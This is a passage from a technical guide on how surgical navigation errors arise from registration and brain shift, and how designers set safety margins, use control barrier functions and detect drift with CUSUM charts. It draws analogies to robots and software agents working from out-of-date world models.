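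In all three groups the shift grew and then shrank. Tissue that had been under pressure expanded again or swelled, and in 13 of the 25 patients the brain gained volume between the end of tumour removal and the last scan. In the patients with large tumours, the shift was 19.0 mm after surgeons opened the dura, peaked at 37.6 mm, and fell to 11.8 mm after they closed it. Scans taken only after opening and after closing would have missed the peak. Nabavi and colleagues conclude that interpolating between two scans cannot reconstruct the course of the shift.

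The movement also varied between patients. In 20 of them the brain surface sank steadily after the skull was opened, in four it first bulged outwards, and in one, who had previously had radiotherapy, the scans showed no shift. In one patient the inner wall of the cavity fell back over 75 minutes even though nobody was working on it.

Software can't reliably predict the direction of brain shift by assuming that the brain sinks straight down. Nabavi and colleagues attribute most of the surface movement to gravity, but Bayer and colleagues cite an ultrasound study in which the main direction of shift was on average 60° away from the direction of gravity, and in one case 88°, almost sideways.

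Surgeons often work from simpler figures. *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma* (Harper, Perryman and colleagues, 2026), a review of operations that remove tissue beyond the visible tumour, gives average shifts of 4.6 mm at the surface after the dura is opened and 5.1 mm at the deep edge of the tumour. The first average is close to Maurer's 4.4 mm. The review also gives a maximum of 24 mm, which Nimsky's group measured with an MRI scanner in the operating room. A designer should not treat 24 mm as an upper limit, because it is only the largest value in one group of patients and Nabavi's average for large tumours is well above it.

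Frisken's group measured an average shift of 1.37 mm before tumour removal and 2.79 mm during it. Gerard and colleagues describe that work as a proof of concept in two patients. The shift increased, as expected, but two patients are too few to establish how large it usually is.

### Separating registration error from movement

Many studies measure the error by comparing the preoperative MRI scan with an ultrasound image from the operating room. If a blood vessel appears 6 mm away from its position in the scan, it may have moved 6 mm, or it may not have moved and the registration may have been off by 6 mm from the start.

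In *A comparison of thin-plate spline deformation and finite element modeling*, Frisken, Luo and colleagues measured the error at the start of surgery separately from the movement that followed, using 15 tumour operations from 2017 and 2018. They compared the MRI scan with the first ultrasound image of each operation and found an average mismatch of 5.3 mm in structures below the brain's surface. They then compared 24 pairs of ultrasound images, each pair from a single operation, and found an average shift of 2.5 mm. This second comparison doesn't depend on the MRI registration. On these figures, the starting error was about twice as large as the later movement.

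Frisken and colleagues note that 2.5 mm is less than earlier studies found below the surface. One possible reason is that they had removed the initial error. Another is that surgeons now make smaller openings and control pressure in the skull better, so the brain may actually move less than it did in the 1990s.

Subtracting one total error from another would not have separated them, because errors have directions. Suppose the registration is 5.3 mm out and the tissue then moves 2.5 mm. The total could be anything from 2.8 mm, if the movement happens to cancel part of the error, to 7.8 mm, if both point the same way. If they are at right angles, the total is

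√(5.3² + 2.5²) ≈ 5.9 mm

so the tissue has moved 2.5 mm, but the total error has grown by only 0.6 mm.

Published tables often mix brain shift with registration error. In the review by Gerard and colleagues, the column for "mean brain shift" includes a 5.3 mm figure that Frisken and colleagues call a registration error. The same column lists averages of 6.2, 7.2 and 7.7 mm from three small series, all measured before tumour removal. In a fourth series, by Riva's group, the error was 5.9 mm before the surgeon opened the dura and 7.5 mm after the tumour was out. In Maurer's study, the dura had sunk by only 1.2 mm at the earlier stage, so most of Riva's 5.9 mm was probably there from the start.

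Surface matching can produce initial errors of this size, as it did for Mongen and Willems. *Automatic Image Registration Provides Superior Accuracy Compared with Surface Matching* reports an average error of 6.6 mm with the same method in 22 patients. Laying the patient in a different position can increase the error, because the skin stretches. Furuse, Ikeda and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of surgical position and registration methods on clinical accuracy*, measured the error at markers on the sides of the head in patients lying face down. It was 13.9 mm with a scan taken before the operation and 4.5 mm with one taken in the operating room.

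The distinction affects what a hospital should do. Better registration would remove much of a 6 mm error that was there from the start, but none of a 6 mm error that arises an hour later because the brain has sunk. Repeating the check on bone, as Maurer and colleagues did, helps to tell the two apart. A single check at the start isn't enough, because the alignment with the skull can slip too. *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* lists surgical drapes, the skin incision, retractors and drilling among the causes that earlier studies gave for a steady loss of accuracy.

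### Has the problem been overstated?

Ille, Schwendner and colleagues (2021), in *Tractography for Subcortical Resection of Gliomas Is Highly Accurate*, argue that it has, at least deep in the brain. They studied 78 patients in Munich whose tumours lay near the nerve fibres for movement or language. Before each operation they mapped these fibres with MRI. After removing the tumour, they scanned the patient again and placed the old fibre map on the new scan in two ways. One method only rotated and shifted the map, while the other, elastic fusion, also bent it to follow the calculated deformation of the brain.

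They then measured the shortest distance from the cavity to the fibres with each method. The two distances differed by 1.0 mm on average for both movement and language fibres. In individual patients the difference ranged from 3 mm inwards to 6 mm outwards. Ille and colleagues conclude that even an uncorrected map is highly accurate at this depth.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different places. Maurer and Nabavi measured the surface, where the brain loses its support first. *Investigation of intraoperative brain deformation* (1998), an MRI study, found very little movement in the midline, the opposite half of the brain, or most structures on the same side. The exceptions were structures within 1 cm of the tumour or directly above the surgical site in the direction of gravity. But location can't explain all of the disagreement, because the fibres in Munich were on average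 only about 3 mm from the cavity, well inside that 1 cm zone.

The method probably explains some of the rest. Because Ille and colleagues aligned one MRI scan with another, their 1 mm figure excludes the initial error in aligning the scan with the patient. The change in shortest distance also doesn't capture fibres sliding along the cavity wall. The distance cannot fall below zero, so if both methods put the fibres in contact with the cavity, the recorded difference is zero however far apart the two maps are. The team also filled the cavity with fluid and closed it before scanning, which may have pushed its walls partly back into place.

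The corrected positions are also software estimates. Ille and colleagues checked them in four patients by stimulating the fibres electrically. The uncorrected map agreed with the stimulation in two patients, and the corrected map in all four. With only four selected patients, this is weak evidence, but it is the most direct test in the study.

Ille and colleagues have a good case against applying surface measurements to deep fibres, but a weaker one for trusting the old map in any one patient, because a few millimetres can matter a great deal. The cavity was an average of 1.1 mm from the fibres in patients left with permanent new movement problems, against 5.0 mm in those without. They also note that inward movement, which earlier studies found in up to half of patients, makes an operation riskier than the old map suggests. A patient whose boundary is 3 mm out in the dangerous direction is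 still at risk, even if the average movement is only 1 mm.

### What carries over to other agents

The pattern of the error carries over to other settings better than its size. A single accuracy figure for a whole world model is likely to mislead, because some parts change much faster than others. In a warehouse, the pillars stay put while the pallets near the loading door move all day. A robot can use the pillars as a fixed reference, as Maurer and colleagues used the skull. If the pillars no longer match the map, the robot has lost its position, but if only the pallets don't match, the warehouse has changed.

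Time since the last update is also a poor guide to the error. In Nabavi's patients, the shift depended on the stage of the operation and was largest just after the surgeons had removed the most tissue. Likewise, a software agent that reorganises a company's folders can invalidate its own list of protected folders, and the more folders it moves, the less reliable the list becomes. The agent's actions since the last update matter at least as much as the time that has passed.

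The millimetre figures don't apply to other settings. They come from small groups of patients at specialised hospitals, and they may not even describe brain surgery today if smaller openings have reduced the shift. Other organs also move differently. The liver, for instance, moves with every breath, so the error can rise and fall within seconds.

Surgery has two advantages that many other systems lack. Brain tissue is connected, so measuring how one point has moved helps estimate how the tissue beside it has moved, whereas finding one renamed file doesn't help a software agent predict which others were renamed. Surgeons can also see the anatomy around the cavity once it is open, and Gerard and colleagues ask whether they still need highly accurate navigation at that point. An agent that knows its files only through an index can't make a similar direct check unless somebody gives it a way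 to inspect the files themselves.

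## Setting a margin that covers the error

Registration is never exact and tissue moves afterwards, so a designer has to keep the tool further from a nerve than a perfect scan would require. This extra distance is called a margin. The 2 mm clearance in the earlier example was a margin, but the example included no reason for choosing 2 mm rather than 1 or 5.

Designers choose the number in three main ways.

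| Margin | How the designer sets it | What the designer has to know | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | One distance everywhere, usually a measured error plus a buffer | The largest likely error anywhere along the boundary | The error is larger in some places or directions, or grows later |
| Statistical | Wide enough to give a chosen probability of a breach | How the errors are distributed, including rare large ones | The assumed distribution is wrong, or the world has moved since |
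| Age-based | Initial error plus the maximum speed of change times the age of the data | Upper limits on the initial error and on the speed | Something moves faster than the limit, or changes without moving |

### One distance everywhere

A uniform margin is the easiest to set and check. *MINARO DRS*, a study of a robot that helps surgeons remove bone from the spine, shows one way to set it. Participants milled a groove in a block of hard plastic, which cuts much like bone, while a virtual fixture kept the tool inside the planned outline. The largest registration error at the tool tip was 0.59 mm. The researchers added a buffer to this and moved the virtual fixture inwards by 1 mm, which left about 0.4 mm for all other sources of error.

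Some uniform margins are much thinner. *Image-Based Planning of Minimally Traumatic Inner Ear Access for Robotic Cochlear Implantation* (Mueller, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) describes how to plan paths for a robot that drills a narrow tunnel to the cochlea, the organ of hearing, so that a surgeon can insert an electrode. Hard constraints keep the drill at least 0.4 mm from the facial nerve and at least 0.3 mm from several other structures, including the chorda tympani, a nerve that carries taste. There were no reference values for the structures inside the cochlea, so the team chose 0.2 mm because the robot's reported error averaged 0.15 mm with a standard deviation of 0.08 mm.

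A margin of 0.2 mm is 0.6 standard deviations above the average error. If the errors are roughly normal, about a quarter of tunnels would be more than 0.2 mm off. Many of those would do no harm, because the error matters only if it is towards the structure, and the planned path may leave more room than the minimum. Mueller and colleagues also add a soft constraint that favours paths further from these structures, partly because of the robot's limited accuracy. But the software weighs that preference against two others, so the only distance it guarantees is 0.2 mm.

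A uniform margin is also a poor fit for target registration error, which grows with distance from the fiducials and can be larger in one direction than in another. Suppose the error around a nerve is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.3 mm from side to side and 0.9 mm in depth. For a breach rate of 0.1%, the margin has to be 3.09 standard deviations wide, or 0.93 mm at the sides and 2.78 mm in depth. If the designer uses 2.78 mm everywhere, the robot leaves almost 2 mm of bone at each side that it could have removed safely. A compromise of 1.85 mm is still too wide at the sides, and its breach rate in depth is about 2%, 20 times the intended rate.

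### Choosing the probability of a breach

Siebold and colleagues deal with this problem in *Safety margins in robotic bone milling* (2016). Their example is mastoidectomy, in which a surgeon or robot mills away bone behind the ear and has to come close to vital nerves.

The surgeon specifies a safety level, for example a 99.9% chance of sparing the nerve. The method also needs a statistical model of the registration error. For fiducials, this describes how far off their recorded positions tend to be, and in which directions. A simulation repeats the registration many times with errors drawn from the model, and each repetition puts the nerve in a slightly different place relative to the robot. From the spread of these positions, the software calculates how thick the margin must be at each point around the nerve to reach the surgeon's safety level, with a thicker margin where registration is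 less certain.

Siebold and colleagues applied the method to CT scans of five temporal bones, the part of the skull that contains the ear. In every case, the margins met the safety level the surgeon specified. Because these were calculations on scans, they show that the method achieves that level provided that the error model is right. Testing the error model is much harder, because a team would need about 3,000 independent trials without a breach to be 95% confident that breaches happen less than 0.1% of the time.

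Registration is only one source of error. A later extension of the method also accounts for image distortion, inaccuracy in the robot's joints and bending of the robot under load. The researchers calculated margins around several structures on a scan of one cadaver head. Including these sources makes the error model more complete, but each one needs its own measurements. A margin that leaves out a large source of error will be too thin, however carefully the software shapes it.

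Siebold's dissertation, *Algorithms for Advancing the Patient-Personalization of Preoperative Planning in Image-Guided Robotic Surgery*, adapts the method to any type of registration and applies it to kidney tumours. Here the margin is healthy tissue that the surgeon removes around the tumour to avoid leaving any tumour behind, but patients do best in the long run if they keep as much of the kidney as possible. For all four tumours tested, the shaped margin was smaller than one of constant thickness. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a better error model can reduce false refusals without reducing safety.

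All these margins cover the error at registration. If the anatomy moves later, the probability of a breach can rise sharply. Suppose the error along the tool's path is normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 mm, and the designer sets a margin of 3.09 mm. A tool that goes right up to the boundary reaches the nerve only if the error is more than 3.09 mm in the dangerous direction, which happens 0.1% of the time. If the nerve then moves 2 mm towards the tool, an error of more than 1.09 mm is enough, which happens about 14% of the time.

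| Movement towards the tool | Chance of a breach with a 3.09 mm margin | Margin needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0.1% | 3.09 mm |
| 1 mm | 1.8% | 4.09 mm |
| 2 mm | 14% | 5.09 mm |
| 3 mm | 46% | 6.09 mm |
| 5 mm | 97% | 8.09 mm |

The last row isn't extreme for brain surgery, since the brain surface in Maurer's study sank further than that on average.

If the designer expects movement but doesn't know its direction, they can include it in the error model. For example, if the movement has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 mm, and is independent of the registration error, the combined standard deviation is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 mm. The old margin would then fail about 8% of the time, and reducing that to 0.1% would require a margin of 6.9 mm. If the tissue tends to move one way, as a sinking brain does, the designer also has to add the average movement to the margin.

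Rare large errors can also make a margin too small. Suppose one registration in 100 goes badly, and its error has a standard deviation of 5 mm instead of 1 mm. The overall breach rate rises from 0.1% to almost 0.4%, and nearly three-quarters of the breaches come from the bad 1%. A team that measured 50 registrations could easily have seen no bad ones. Conformal calibration, which sets a margin from a ranked list of past errors, does not assume a normal distribution, but it too needs past errors that resemble future ones.

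A designer should also ask how often the agent will approach the boundary. A surgeon may accept a 0.1% risk once per operation, but a warehouse robot that takes the same risk at each of 1,000 boundaries a day would breach one a day on average.

### Adding the age of the data

For an age-based margin, the designer needs two limits instead of a distribution. Let e be the largest possible distance between the recorded surface and the real one at the moment of the scan, and let v be the highest speed at which the real surface can move. After a time t the surface has moved by at most v × t. In the worst case this movement adds directly to the initial error, so the real surface can be no further from its recorded position than

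margin = e + v × t

In the nerve example, the recorded surface is 50 mm along the tool's path. If e is 1 mm and the tissue can't move faster than 0.1 mm a minute, the margin is 1 mm straight after the scan and 4 mm half an hour later. The tip must then stop at 46 mm. A new scan resets the age to zero and the margin to 1 mm.

The age should run from when the sensor took the measurement to the end of the action that depends on it. If the data are two seconds old and the software approves a movement that lasts five seconds, the margin has to cover seven seconds.

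*Distributionally Robust Acceleration Control Barrier Filter for Efficient UAV Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) enlarges the clearance around an obstacle to cover Δ, the drone's total delay between sensing something and acting on it. The added clearance is at most v × Δ + ½ × a × Δ², where v and a are the drone's limits on speed and acceleration. With limits of 5 m/s and 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, that is at most 1.08 m. The first term, 1 m, already covers a drone flying at its top speed, so the other 8 cm is extra.

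Margins of this kind are usually the same in every direction. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) criticises this, because a drone can't change its thrust equally fast in all directions. Its method calculates how hard the drone could push away from a particular obstacle within the next control step, so a drone already tilted away from a wall can fly closer to it than one tilted towards it.

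The speed limit is the hardest part to set. An average speed won't work, because a surface that moves slowly for 50 minutes may move quickly for one. Brain shift depends on the stage of the operation, so a limit that holds at every moment would be far above the average. The highest speed anyone has measured is not a true limit either. The limit is easier to set for moving machinery, because a motor or gearbox determines the maximum speed.

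### Barrier functions for a moving world

A margin says where the boundary is, but a robot also has to slow down in time to respect it. Engineers often do this with a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states. The version for a changing world requires every command u to satisfy

∂h/∂t + L_f h + L_g h · u ≥ −α(h)

The left side splits the rate of change of h by cause. L_f h is the change that would happen without any command, for example because the robot is coasting. L_g h · u is the change that the command produces. ∂h/∂t is the change that would happen even if the robot stood still, usually because something else is moving. On the right, α is a function that is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition therefore allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary, only slowly near it, and not at all at the boundary itself.

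*Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (Sankaranarayanan, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which also requires that, at every position and time, at least one available command satisfies the condition.

Consider a robot that drives straight at a wall and must stay 0.3 m away from it, while the wall moves towards the robot at 0.5 m/s. Let h be the distance to the wall minus 0.3 m. The robot sets its speed u directly, so L_f h is zero. Driving forward at u makes h fall at the rate u, and the wall's movement makes it fall by another 0.5 m every second. With the simple choice α(h) = h, in units of metres and seconds, the condition becomes

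−0.5 − u ≥ −h, or u ≤ h − 0.5

At 2.3 m from the wall, h is 2 and the robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s. When h falls to 0.5, the robot has to stop, and any closer it has to back away. At h = 0 it would retreat exactly as fast as the wall advances. The distance approaches 0.3 m but never falls below it.

Without the ∂h/∂t term, the condition becomes u ≤ h, and the robot may start at 2 m/s. If it always drives as fast as the rule allows, it reaches h = 0 after 1.6 seconds. The rule then allows the robot to stand still while the wall keeps coming. Once h is negative, the rule requires the robot to back away, but too slowly. The wall hits it about 2.5 seconds after the start, even though the software had the wall's exact position throughout and lacked only its speed.

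A wider margin could have prevented this collision. The robot's retreat matches the wall's speed when h is −0.5 m, so another 0.5 m of margin would have preserved the original 0.3 m. In general, the extra margin needed is the wall's speed divided by the slope of α. A designer who can't measure ∂h/∂t can add this margin instead, as long as the wall's speed has a known limit.

Adding the term ∂h/∂t to the formula helps only if something measures how the wall moves. If the software calculates the term from a map that nobody updates, the wall stands still on that map, so the result is zero.

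*Safe-SAGE* (2026) measures it by comparing successive maps. The software shifts the previous map to compensate for the robot's own movement, subtracts the old value of h from the new one at each point and divides by the time between the maps. This works for any moving object without the need to identify it, but it gives an average over the last interval, so it lags if an obstacle suddenly speeds up. *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions* (2026) takes the speed of approach from the Doppler shift of a radar echo, which a single reading can provide. But the radar updates 20 times a second and the filter runs 50 times a second, so the filter uses each reading for two or three decisions.

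A robot's own shape can also make ∂h/∂t differ from zero. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues worked with a four-legged robot that needs more clearance in some directions than others. When it turns on the spot, its safety zone turns too and can swing towards a fixed rock. Their ∂h/∂t covers this rotation but not moving obstacles, because the formula treats each point in the latest laser scan as fixed. The robot still operated reliably around moving obstacles in underground tests, even when its estimate of its own position suddenly jumped. Frequent scans taken from the robot itself can evidently make up for leaving out the obstacles' speeds if the obstacles don't move far between scans, but a surgical system that works from yesterday's scan can't rely on that.

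A correct condition is also of little use if the robot can't respond in time. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, points out that a robot's speed or direction can make a collision unavoidable while it is still some distance from an obstacle. Derajić therefore reduces the measured distance by an amount that depends on how the robot can move. In simulations for *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions* (2025), several kinds of vehicle had to avoid a growing obstacle. One that could move in any direction went right up to the obstacle's edge, then moved partly backwards as it went round. The less agile vehicles had to start turning earlier.

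### A guaranteed distance from moving obstacles

*Distance-Certified Safe Control in Unknown Environments via Spatio-Temporal Composition of Gaussian Processes* (Zarabini, Di Gregorio and Notarstefano, 2026) combines an age-based margin with the time-varying condition. The method guarantees that a robot keeps a minimum distance from obstacles it knows only through periodic scans.

A sensor records points on the obstacles' edges every 0.12 seconds. From each scan, the software builds a smooth function that is negative near the recorded points and positive further away. The function's form comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a function from scattered points. The software makes the negative region wide enough to cover the required distance, the gaps between the points and any movement during the scan's lifetime of 0.84 seconds.

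At any moment several scans are still valid, and the software takes a weighted average of their functions. Each scan's weight rises smoothly from zero and returns to zero when the scan expires, so the boundary never jumps when a new scan arrives. A weighted average can't be larger than the largest value in it, so wherever the average is zero or more, at least one valid scan's function is too, and one such scan is enough to guarantee the distance.

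The simulated robot was a disc 30 cm across that had to stay at least 15 cm from every obstacle. The software enforced this by keeping a point at the front of the robot at least about 90 cm from the nearest recorded point.

| Part of the distance | Size |
|---|---|
| Required gap between the robot's body and an obstacle | 0.15 m |
| Robot's radius, and the offset of the controlled point from its centre | 0.30 m |
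| Movement of obstacles: 0.19 m/s × 0.84 s | 0.16 m |
| Gaps between the recorded points | 0.28 m |
| Allowance for smoothing | 0.01 m |

Coarse data cost more than old data here. A finer scan would save more space than a faster one.

The robot had to reach a target 48 m away among static and moving obstacles. Zarabini and colleagues tried three settings of α, from one that made the robot slow down early to one 100 times as steep, and the robot kept the required distance with all three. The simulation was designed to meet the method's assumptions, including an overhead camera that saw the complete outline of every obstacle, so it checks the mathematics more than it tests the method in a real building.

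The speed limit of 0.19 m/s is very low compared with walking speed, which is about 1.4 m/s. At walking speed, the allowance for movement would be 1.18 m instead of 0.16 m, bringing the total to about 1.9 m. The proof also assumes that the filter can always find an allowed command. A robot with a wall behind it and a trolley coming towards it may not have one.

### When the margin leaves no room

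Widening a margin reduces false permissions but increases false refusals, and a wide enough margin can cover the whole working area. The tunnel to the cochlea runs between the facial nerve and the chorda tympani. The drill is 1.8 mm wide there, and margins of 0.4 and 0.3 mm bring the space it needs to 2.5 mm. Mueller and colleagues planned the operation on models of eight ears, and in one of them the passage was too narrow for any path. In the others, the area where the drill could safely enter the inner ear ranged from 0.07 to 1.57 mm². Tripling the margins between the nerves to allow for larger errors would raise the space needed to 3.9 mm and rule out the operation for some patients who could have had it.

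Zarabini and colleagues' simulated robot has a similar problem in corridors. It is 30 cm wide but needs a gap of about 1.8 m to pass between two obstacles. If the obstacles moved at walking speed, it would need about 3.8 m.

An age-based margin keeps growing until it leaves no room. Suppose a 2 mm tool has to pass between two blood vessels 10 mm apart, with 4 mm of space on each side when it is in the middle. With the earlier limits of 1 mm for the initial error and 0.1 mm a minute for movement, the margins use up that space after 30 minutes. From then on, the constraint rules out every path, even if neither vessel has moved. In a warehouse where people walk at 1.4 m/s, a one-minute-old map would need a margin of 84 m. A designer can calculate in advance when the margins will use up the available space, and therefore how often the system needs fresh data.

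Widening the margin only where a mistake would be worst saves some space. In *Safe-SAGE*, for example, the robot stays further from people than from walls.

No margin is wide enough if the world changes faster than the assumed limit. In the proof by Zarabini and colleagues, the speed limit applies to the whole set of obstacles. If somebody puts down a box 5 m from any other obstacle, the nearest edge of that set in effect jumps 5 m instantly, and the guarantee no longer holds until the sensor has seen the box. A knock to a surgical reference marker also breaks the limit, because it can shift every boundary much faster than tissue moves.

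A margin measured in millimetres also doesn't help when the robot's record identifies the wrong object. If a household robot's record points to the wrong cloth, a wider zone around that cloth still leaves the robot free to use the paint-soaked one. The designer can restrict more objects, for example by banning the use of every dark cloth on the counter until somebody has checked them. That works only if the designer knows which objects the robot could confuse and the robot can do its job without any of them.

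## Detecting that the model has gone out of date

A margin covers only as much error as its designer allowed for. To detect when the real error exceeds that, someone or something has to keep comparing the world model with the world while the agent works. In June 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that accuracy errors in surgical navigation had led to deaths and serious injuries, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017). The FDA believed that many factors contributed and that no particular system was riskier than the others.

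### The procedure

Suppose a surgeon wants to know whether a scan still matches the patient.

1. Choose what to observe. The surgeon picks a landmark that is easy to recognise by eye, such as a notch in the bone or a fork in a blood vessel.
2. Predict the observation from the model. The scan and the registration together give the landmark's expected position.
3. Compare the two. The surgeon touches the landmark with a tracked tool, and the software calculates how far the tip is from the expected position.
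4. Set an alarm threshold. It has to be above the usual measurement error but below the error that the margin can absorb. If no number meets both conditions, the system needs a better sensor or a wider margin.
5. Decide what an alarm triggers, before the operation starts.

Medtronic's response to a fault in its brain biopsy software is an example of the last step. According to the FDA recall record, the on-screen depth gauge could get out of sync with the rest of the display and show the needle in the wrong position. Medtronic (2021) told surgeons to compare the gauge with two other readings on the screen and to use a mechanical depth stop on the needle. It also told them to stop using the system if navigation seemed inaccurate and they couldn't restore its accuracy.

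Comparing readings on one screen can reveal a faulty gauge, but not a tracking error that affects every reading. The mechanical stop is useful because it limits the needle without relying on the display.

### Where to check

As with the first test of a registration, the check should use points that are close to the boundary and were not used in the fit. *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* shows how much the choice of landmark matters. In 293 brain operations, the surgeon used a microscope that overlaid the scan on the view of the patient. Checks against bone found a mismatch in 2 of 85 cases, while checks against blood vessels on the brain's surface found a mismatch in 43 of 242. The average correction for the vessels was 3 mm.

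The two groups of patients differed, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the earlier finding that the brain moves while the skull stays put. A team that checked only bone would probably have passed most of those 43 registrations. That check could pass while a boundary around a vessel was 3 mm out of place.

A check can also miss an error because of the error's direction. The surgeon corrected a mismatch by sliding and turning the overlay within the microscope's plane of focus. An error along the line of sight is much harder to see this way, so when a tool advances along that line, the check is weakest in the direction the tool is moving.

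The timing of the reference recording matters too. Some teams drill small holes in the skull around the opening, record their positions and return to them later, which reveals any slip since the recording. If the reference marker had already moved during draping, the recorded positions contain that error and later checks will pass.

Checking one landmark is not enough, because the head may have turned about that point. A turn of 3° would leave the landmark in place but move a nerve 50 mm away by 2.6 mm. The FDA (2020) attributed the misplacement of deep brain stimulation electrodes to undetected patient movement. The FDA recall record shows that Medtronic told hospitals to check several known landmarks before relying on a registration.

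### Adding up small errors

A single reading often can't distinguish a real change from measurement noise. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up small errors that keep recurring in the same direction. iTeh Standards' *Control charts* describes a standard for such detectors, which factories use to monitor production. After each reading, the software calculates

S = max(0, S + error − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds H. The error here is the amount by which the reading exceeds its normal level, measured in standard deviations of the normal readings. The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from piling up, and designers often set it to half the shift they want to detect. The zero in the formula stops a long run of good readings from building up credit that could hide a later fault.

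*Study on the clinical application of pulsed DC magnetic technology* provides a short series to try this on. It reports the average position error of a navigation system at five points during brain surgery. In the control group, the first average was 0.79 mm with a standard deviation of 0.23 mm, which can serve as the normal level. With k = 0.5:

| Time of measurement | Average error | Excess, in standard deviations | S |
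|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening the dura | 0.79 mm | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| About 20 minutes after | 0.95 mm | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| About 45 minutes after | 1.28 mm | 2.13 | 1.83 |
| About 70 minutes after | 1.34 mm | 2.39 | 3.72 |
| About 84 minutes after | 1.45 mm | 2.87 | 6.09 |

In the third row, for example, S is 0.20 + 2.13 − 0.5 = 1.83. If H is 4, the alarm goes off at the last measurement. A simple alarm set three standard deviations above normal, at 1.48 mm, would never have gone off. Readings from one patient would vary more than these averages, so the series illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show how well the detector would perform in an operation.

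To choose H, designers use the average run length, which is the average number of readings before an alarm. If nothing has changed, every alarm is false and the run should be long. After a real change it should be short. SAS, a statistics software company, publishes these figures for k = 0.5:

| H | No change | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
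| 4 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

Raising H by 1 nearly triples the time between false alarms but adds only two readings to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. The simple three-standard-deviation alarm does much worse on small shifts. It gives a false alarm every 741 readings on average and takes 44 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation. But it is faster on large shifts, taking 1.2 readings on average to detect one of four standard deviations, against 2.0 for a CUSUM with H = 5, so a designer may want to run both.

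All these figures assume independent, normally distributed readings and a detector that checks for errors in one direction. Checking both directions with H = 5 halves the time between false alarms, to 465 readings.

A registration can be wrong from the first reading, before S has had time to grow. JMP, another statistics software provider, describes starting S above zero as a remedy. This speeds up the first alarm and has little effect on false alarms.

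No choice of H can make up for tracking the wrong quantity. *Fiducial registration error as a statistical process control metric in image-guidance radiotherapy* (Ung and Wee, 2011) considers tracking FRE when treating prostate cancer. A rise in FRE could reveal that a marker has moved, but a steady FRE does not show that target registration error (TRE) is low, because the two are independent under ordinary random error.

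### From delay to exposure

The harm a delay in detection can cause depends on what the agent does in the meantime. A designer can estimate how much the agent will do by multiplying the number of readings before the alarm by the number of actions, or the distance travelled, between readings, then adding anything it does between the alarm and a full stop.

With H = 5 and a shift of one standard deviation, the average delay is 10.4 readings. A warehouse robot that takes one reading a second and drives at 1.2 m/s will cover about 12.5 m before the alarm. A software agent that checks its list of protected folders after every 50 deletions will make about 520 deletions before the alarm. These are averages, and some runs will take longer, so a designer who needs to limit wrong deletions should not treat 520 as the maximum.

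More frequent checks reduce exposure but produce more false alarms per hour. At one reading every five minutes, the 931 readings between false alarms take more than three days. At one reading a second, they take less than 16 minutes, so the robot would stop unnecessarily about four times an hour, which is too often to be acceptable. If the pattern in the table continues, setting H = 10 would lengthen that interval to about 40 hours, with a detection delay of about 20 seconds, or 24 m of driving. In practice, false alarms would probably be more frequent, because readings a second apart tend to share the same noise.

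The published run lengths also assume a sudden shift that stays the same size. The software package *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides separate calculations for gradual drift. Suppose, for example, that tissue moves towards the tool at 0.1 mm a minute, the surgeon checks every five minutes, and the standard deviation of the measurement is 0.5 mm. The error then grows by one standard deviation between checks. Ignoring noise, S is 0.5, 2.0, 4.5 and 8.0 at the first four checks. With H = 5, the alarm comes after 20 minutes, when the tissue has moved 2 mm and used up that much of the margin.

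The margin must therefore include 2 mm for movement before the alarm, plus the initial error and any movement while the team responds. Without checks, the margin for an hour-long operation would have to include 6 mm for movement alone. Lowering H to 4 would trigger the alarm earlier, at 15 minutes, and reduce the margin by another 0.5 mm, but it would also cause more false alarms.

### Three kinds of change

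Different detectors catch different kinds of change. Observations change when a pallet is no longer where the map shows it. Dynamics change when the same action has a different effect, for instance when a robot rolls further on a wet floor. What counts as harm can also change while everything looks and behaves as before. If a court orders a company to preserve a folder of old emails, deleting them becomes harmful even though the files are the same.

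| Detector | Changed observations | Changed dynamics | Changed meaning of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching or viewing a landmark | Yes, near the landmark | No | No |
| Comparing each action's result with its prediction | Only if the change affects the result | Yes, for actions the agent takes | No |
| Comparing whole paths with earlier ones | Only if the path changes | Only if the path changes | No |
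| Asking people to judge recent decisions | Only if it causes wrong decisions | Only if it causes wrong decisions | Yes, if they know the new rule |

Only people, or records that people keep up to date, can supply the last kind of evidence.

### Detecting changed dynamics from paths

Lee and Shim (2025), in *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures*, test a way to detect changes in an environment's dynamics without modelling them. If the dynamics change, an agent that follows the same rules will tend to take different paths. Their method records each path as a list of states and measures how much two lists differ. One measure, the Levenshtein distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. For example, the path A, B, E, C is one insertion away from A, B, C.

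The first test was a maze of 25 squares. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Lee and Shim generated 1,000 runs and compared each one with the best path. Then they added random noise to the probabilities, generated new runs and tested whether the average difference from the best path had changed. They used four levels of noise and two kinds of agent, one that always made the same choice in a given square and one that chose partly at random.

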